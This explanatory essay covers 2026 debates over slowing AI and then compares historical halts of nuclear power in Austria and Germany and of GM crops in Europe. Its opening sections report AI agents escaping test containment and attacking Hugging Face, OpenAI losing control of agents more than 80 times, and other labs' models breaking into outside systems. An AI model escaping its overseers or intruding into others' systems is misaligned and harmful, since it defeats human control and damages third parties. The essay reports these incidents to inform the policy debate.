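Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. He also calls its testing a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

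Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, and his case does not require proof that AI could take over the world. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also uses OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the risk. This is reasonable, but it could encourage other companies to say less about risks.

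OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

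The state wants OpenAI to pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations by both companies named, they would owe at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer as a separate violation, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion for a million customers. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably improve safety more than any of these payments.

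The nuisance claim may be the harder one to prove, because the known damage is small and much of the argument concerns what could happen. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is a weak defence for a company accused of endangering the public, but it does point to a limit of lawsuits. A judgment against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose models have also broken into other organisations' systems. No court had ruled on either claim by the day after Bonta filed the suit.

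### The Pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (formal teaching letter) of his papacy, on 25 May 2026. Its main subject is AI. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* quotes his call for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Leo wants strong laws, independent oversight and less competition between AI companies. He also says people should "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from a competitive, warlike way of thinking, not abandoning it. Much of the letter deals with autonomous weapons and the power of a few corporations.

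Leo wrote before Amodei called for a slowdown, so he was not repeating the companies' autumn warnings. But Anthropic took part in the launch. Ahmed reports in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI* that the company's co-founder Chris Olah sat beside Leo and said, "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Olah admitted that every frontier laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Critics could take this as candour or good publicity, and it may have been both.

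The encyclical may influence some of the Church's 1.4 billion members who would ignore an open letter from computer scientists. It does not bind governments, and no law or company decision can yet be traced to it.

### Slow, regulate or ban

Polls from the autumn of 2026 found broad support for slowing and regulating AI. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. Regulation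 had even more support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

CBS found low support for stopping AI development in general, while 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. These results can be consistent because the institute asked about a future system, and a person can want to keep today's chatbots and forbid superintelligence. The 64% combines people who want a conditional halt with people who want a permanent one, so it is weak evidence of support for the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

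People may answer a poll without thinking about what they would give up. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly half said the same about competing with China. Some people must have called both important, and these answers do not show which they would choose if a slowdown meant losing the American lead.

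### Doubts about the people who give the warnings

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes but should not set the pace of AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would be ready for rules based on its own practices, and that the company will revise the proposals when they get in its way. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which supports his last point.

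Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is about money. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, Karpf expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of it, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. He compares the arrangement to that between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's false accounts. METR's finding in November that Anthropic had understated its acceleration counts against the comparison, but one unwelcome report is not enough evidence that evaluators will stay independent for years. Amodei later asked for a law, which partly answers Karpf, whose main complaint was that the industry wanted to regulate itself.

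Anthropic had a conflict of interest when Amodei published his September essay, because it was preparing to sell shares. By Karpf's account, it was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors can take a warning that AI may soon do most research by itself as a sign of how much such a product might earn. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed new capital. David Sacks blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

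But warning about a product is a risky way to advertise it, because the warnings give legislators reasons to ban it and lawyers evidence for their lawsuits. Amodei repeated his warning after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, and this time asked for a law that would let officials stop his company's training runs. OpenAI cancelled a finished model and now uses a good deal of its computing power for monitoring. The warnings are therefore unlikely to be pure marketing, but the companies could still have mixed motives, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay.

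Many of the people who gave warnings had less to gain than the chief executives. Coxon gave up his job and his unvested shares. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement, and most of them neither run a company nor hold public office. Some own shares and so have a financial interest, but a junior engineer's signature does little to raise the share price.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill. She also thinks AI companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres.

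Her concern is reasonable, because politicians have limited time and Sanders's own bills compete for it. But the autumn's warnings did not stop voters from restricting data centres over electricity bills and pollution. The present and future dangers also overlap. The ABC News report lists uncontrolled hacking among the neglected harms, and Amodei uses it as his main example of how a catastrophe might begin. Better containment and outside inspection would help with both kinds of danger, though not with electricity bills or the lawful use of AI in war.

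### Whether a warning is sincere, and whether it is true

People can sincerely believe a warning or profit from it whether or not it is true. A firm that sells locks has a reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, but the risk is still real. Karpf's argument is therefore mainly about who should make the rules, and it gives little evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Motives do affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

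new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real. If a chief executive would give a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, because alarm is good for business, the warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 14%. An employee who loses money by speaking out might do so 30% of the time if the danger is real and 5% if it is not, so that warning would raise the estimate to 40%. A thousand signatures should not count as a thousand separate warnings, because colleagues read the same reports and influence one another.

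Some evidence for the warnings depends much less on anyone's motives. Hugging Face was attacked whether or not Anthropic wanted to sell shares, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to tell a prosecutor that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. These incidents support the warnings that companies cannot reliably contain their current models. The chance that much more capable models would cause a catastrophe can still only be forecast, and even honest forecasters can be wrong.

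## What public opposition did to nuclear power and modified crops

Public opposition has kept some technologies out of whole countries for decades. Austrians voted in 1978 not to start a finished nuclear power station, Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Other countries kept using both technologies, so researchers can estimate the harm these halts caused and the harm they prevented.

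### Austria's finished power station

The nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, 35 km west of Vienna, had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum on it. The strongest argument for opening it was "We can't waste all that money!", according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. The movement against the plant had started small, and the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes an early protest march across the country by eight people. In 1977 the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant. Kreisky, a Social Democrat, later hinted that he would resign if he lost the vote, which gave conservatives a second reason to vote no.

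On 5 November 1,606,308 people, or 50.47%, voted against the Zwentendorf plant, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. If about 15,000 of them had voted for it instead, the plant would have opened. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but the owners kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985 in case the ban was lifted. *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Utilities built a coal-fired station nearby. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, few Austrian politicians wanted to reopen the question.

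### Germany's exit and France's expansion

In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, for months. A court interrupted the work, and the utility never built the plant. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), hundreds of thousands of people opposed nuclear power at Gorleben, where the state government failed to establish a permanent store for radioactive waste. The Green party, founded in 1980, took the cause into parliament and entered the federal government in 1998. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* records an agreement two years later to close every reactor by 2022.

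Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. Merkel took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline almost at once and soon restored the 2022 deadline. The war in Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

France had large protests too, but it now has 57 reactors. In 1974, after oil prices had quadrupled, its government chose a huge building programme without holding a referendum. The country had little domestic coal or gas, a single state-owned utility built the plants, and the voting system gave the Greens few seats. Opponents stopped a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany, after François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981. Nuclear power supplies about two thirds of France's electricity, and French electricity produces less than a fifth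 as much carbon dioxide per unit as German electricity. But building new reactors has become harder. The newest, at Flamanville, started up in 2024, twelve years late, and cost about four times its original budget.

### What replaced the German reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if Germany had kept open the ten reactors it closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations to predict each station's output, then ran it with and without the closed reactors. On data not used in training, the model's predictions explained 93% of the variation in the stations' annual output.

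The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with brown coal making up most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions from power stations were 13% higher than they would have been. The smoke caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, which the economists valued at $7.9 million each, a standard figure for what Germans would pay to reduce their risk of dying:

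1,100 × $7.9 million ≈ $8.7 billion

| Yearly effect of the closures | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | about 12 |

The estimated cost of deaths is the least certain. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the power stations, gave $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion, partly because it counted only people living within 20 km. The journal version, published two years later as *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

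WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, blames the phase-out for 24,000 deaths since 2011, or 30 per TWh of lost nuclear power, compared with about 21 in the 2020 study. The lower rate is more credible because WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost power until 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the gas and imports that Jarvis and colleagues found.

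Could the reduced risk of an accident have justified the cost? Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer, so the policy would affect 21 years and cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate for the damage at Fukushima is $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if the chance of such an accident in Germany during those years were

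250 ÷ 750 ≈ 33%

The study cites research which, at its most pessimistic, gives a 50% chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years would be

1 − 0.5^(21 × 0.04 ÷ 60) ≈ 1%

A German accident might cost more than Fukushima because Germany's reactors stood closer to big cities, but it would have to cost about thirty times as much for the phase-out to break even. Even if the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, the lowest figure in the journal version, the break-even chance of an accident would be about 10%.

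### The case for the shutdown

Steffi Lemke, the minister responsible for nuclear safety when Germany's last reactors closed, defends the closure in *Germany wise to shut down last nuclear reactors* (Lemke, 2023). She argues that no plant is secure enough to rule out a catastrophe, and that wind and solar power are safer and much cheaper. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

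Defenders of the phase-out also point out that fossil fuels did not replace the lost nuclear power in 2023. Innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2024) reports that fossil generation fell by 26% in the following year, although the country went from exporting about 21 TWh to importing about 23. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear exit one year after* reports that renewable output rose from 237 TWh to nearly 270, which more than covered the loss of just under 30 TWh from the reactors. But Germany could have burned even less coal if it had kept the reactors running alongside the new wind and solar farms.

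The think tank Agora Energiewende (2021) concedes this about the earlier closures, but doubts that renewables would have grown so fast if the reactors had stayed open. Rainer Baake, who helped to write the first exit law, says in Clean Energy Wire's *Why is Germany phasing out nuclear power and why now* that the government created its renewable energy law of 2000 to stop the exit from increasing fossil fuel use. To test a version of this argument, Jarvis and colleagues credited the closures with 30 TWh of extra renewable power a year, which lowered their estimate of the cost only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Their test leaves out the rest of the world, where German subsidies helped to make solar panels cheap. That is the best argument for the German policy as a whole, but a government can subsidise solar panels without closing reactors, and Germany could have closed its coal plants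 first.

### Governments that changed their minds

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in March 2026 that Europe had made a "strategic mistake" in turning away from nuclear power, which supplied a third of its electricity in 1990 and now supplies about 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Made 'Mistake' in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026). Several governments had already changed course. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* reports that Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law. In April 2026 Belgium signed a letter of intent to buy its reactors from their private owner. Italians had rejected nuclear power in referendums after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, but in September their Senate gave final approval to a law letting the government write rules for new plants, though it authorises none yet,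 according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017, and parliament has since voted to lift it. Opponents collected more than 125,000 signatures to force a referendum, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants*, and the vote is due on 28 February 2027. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025, and Spain still plans to close all seven of its reactors by 2035.

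Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how hard a halt can be to undo. Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the phase-out but says nobody can reverse it, DW reports. His coalition partners oppose a return to nuclear power, and he refuses to rely on far-right votes. In June 2026 former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Agora Energiewende notes that the utilities that would have to pay for a restart don't want one, mainly because of the cost.

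### Europe's halt on modified crops

A genetically modified crop contains genes inserted by scientists, often from another species, to give it a trait such as resistance to insects or weedkiller. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, and it sold well. The same year the British government, which had long insisted that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Shoppers became less willing to believe official assurances about food. By the end of 1999 the big British supermarkets had removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

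The European Union approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed the halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food supply. The halt ended after those rules took effect, when the European Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

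By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay", and that six countries had banned EU-approved products without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops were safe. Approvals had already resumed, so the decision changed little on European farms.

European farmers have grown only two modified crops commercially since the halt ended. One is an insect-resistant maize, approved by the EU in 1998 and grown mainly in Spain. The other was a potato for industrial starch, which its maker abandoned in 2012, two years after its approval. A 2015 law lets each country forbid cultivation for reasons other than safety, and most did so. Yet the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya products a year as animal feed, mostly from modified plants. Much of the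 effect of the opposition was therefore to keep cultivation outside Europe.

The losses from opposition to modified crops are difficult to estimate. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were larger in poor countries, so Europe would probably have gained less.

The EU has recently relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes, fell under the old law. Approval could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). Parliament approved a new law on 17 June 2026. Plants whose changes could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding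 will be treated much like conventional crops, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment. Governments may still ban the cultivation of other edited plants, and organic farmers may use neither kind. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* says the rules will apply two years after they enter into force, so farmers must wait until at least mid-2028.

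### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Golden Rice is the most famous example of a useful crop that opposition may have delayed. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced that they had given rice the genes to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year and makes many more vulnerable to fatal infections.

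In 2006 Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million years of healthy life annually. They calculated that Golden Rice would prevent 9% of the loss under pessimistic assumptions and 59% under optimistic ones. Once farmers and families had fully adopted it, the yearly gain would be between

2.3 million × 0.09 ≈ 0.2 million

and

2.3 million × 0.59 ≈ 1.4 million

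years of healthy life. If deficiency stayed at that level, every year of delay would eventually cost one year of these gains. A three-year delay would cost between 0.6 million and 4.1 million healthy years. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman allowed for gradual adoption and concluded in 2014 that India had already lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade. They treated the rice as available from early in the 2000s and attributed the delay to the power of its opponents.

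The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute that starting date. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that grew poorly in the field before switching to another. On this view, activists could not have delayed a crop that was not ready. The crop's supporters reply that strict rules, which governments adopted partly because of the activists, slowed field trials and forced breeders to commit to one line too early. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the opposition probably caused only part of the ten-year delay.

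The number of lives Golden Rice could save is also uncertain. In early trials, vitamin A capsules reduced child deaths by about a quarter, but a trial with a million Indian children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Other remedies for vitamin A deficiency reduce the benefit of Golden Rice. In the Philippines, deficiency among young children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without it.

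Opponents did cause some of the later delay. In 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. The government approved planting in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit at the request of Greenpeace and a farmers' group. The court held that scientists had not agreed that the rice was safe, although regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem. Farmers were already growing the rice by then, so this delay is much easier to blame on the opposition than the one before 2014.

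### Why opposition lasted in some places

Opponents rarely had to persuade a whole country. At Wyhl they needed only to block one site and win in one court, and in Britain they needed to persuade only a few supermarket chains. Insurers mattered too. German law makes farmers who grow modified crops liable if pollen reduces the value of a neighbour's harvest, and insurers have declined to cover that risk. A referendum can settle a question that politicians would rather avoid, but people may vote on a different issue, as Kreisky discovered. The 2026 votes on data centres relied on the same local power over building sites.

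The halts lasted longest where they caused people little visible loss. Germany had plenty of coal, and European shoppers got no obvious benefit from maize that saved a farmer some insecticide. Diabetics benefited from insulin made by modified bacteria, and Europeans have used it since the 1980s with hardly any protest. France, by contrast with Germany, had few alternatives to nuclear power. American farmers had already planted modified soya and maize on a huge scale by the time opposition in Europe peaked, so a ban would have taken away crops they were growing.

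Both technologies continued elsewhere. The world has 415 working reactors, according to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, and farmers plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops a year. But European customers influenced what farmers in other regions grew. Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing export sales.

### What hindsight can and cannot settle

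Nuclear power and modified crops have turned out safer than many opponents feared. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal kills about 25 people in Europe for each TWh of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills fewer than 0.1. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that modified crops on the market were less safe to eat than ordinary ones. But some of the fears had a basis. Chernobyl and Fukushima were disasters, most countries still have no permanent store for their most dangerous nuclear waste, and weeds evolved resistance where farmers relied on a single weedkiller. Pressure from critics and regulators may also have helped make the technologies safe. American nuclear plants began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island had frightened the public.

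It is hard to identify the people who die because a technology was stopped. A reactor accident happens at a known place and time, but no doctor can tell which Germans died because a coal plant ran for longer. Governments considering a halt therefore need to estimate what people will use instead and what harm that will do.

People were not cautious enough about leaded petrol or asbestos. Health experts warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but drivers went on using it for most of the century. Asbestos still kills people who worked with it decades ago. These cases are a reason not to conclude that feared technologies usually prove safe.

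The evidence that reactors and modified crops are safe came largely from countries that kept using them. Reactor accidents did limited damage, and engineers could study their causes. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might not get that chance to learn. The size of the worst case also changes the calculation that counted so heavily against Germany's policy. With the same $250 billion cost of caution and a possible loss a thousand times as large as Fukushima's, the break-even chance would fall from one in three to one in 3,000. Stopping frontier AI might cost far more than $250 billion, so this calculation does not establish whether a halt would be worthwhile. But because the worst case could be so much larger, the good record of nuclear power cannot settle the question either.
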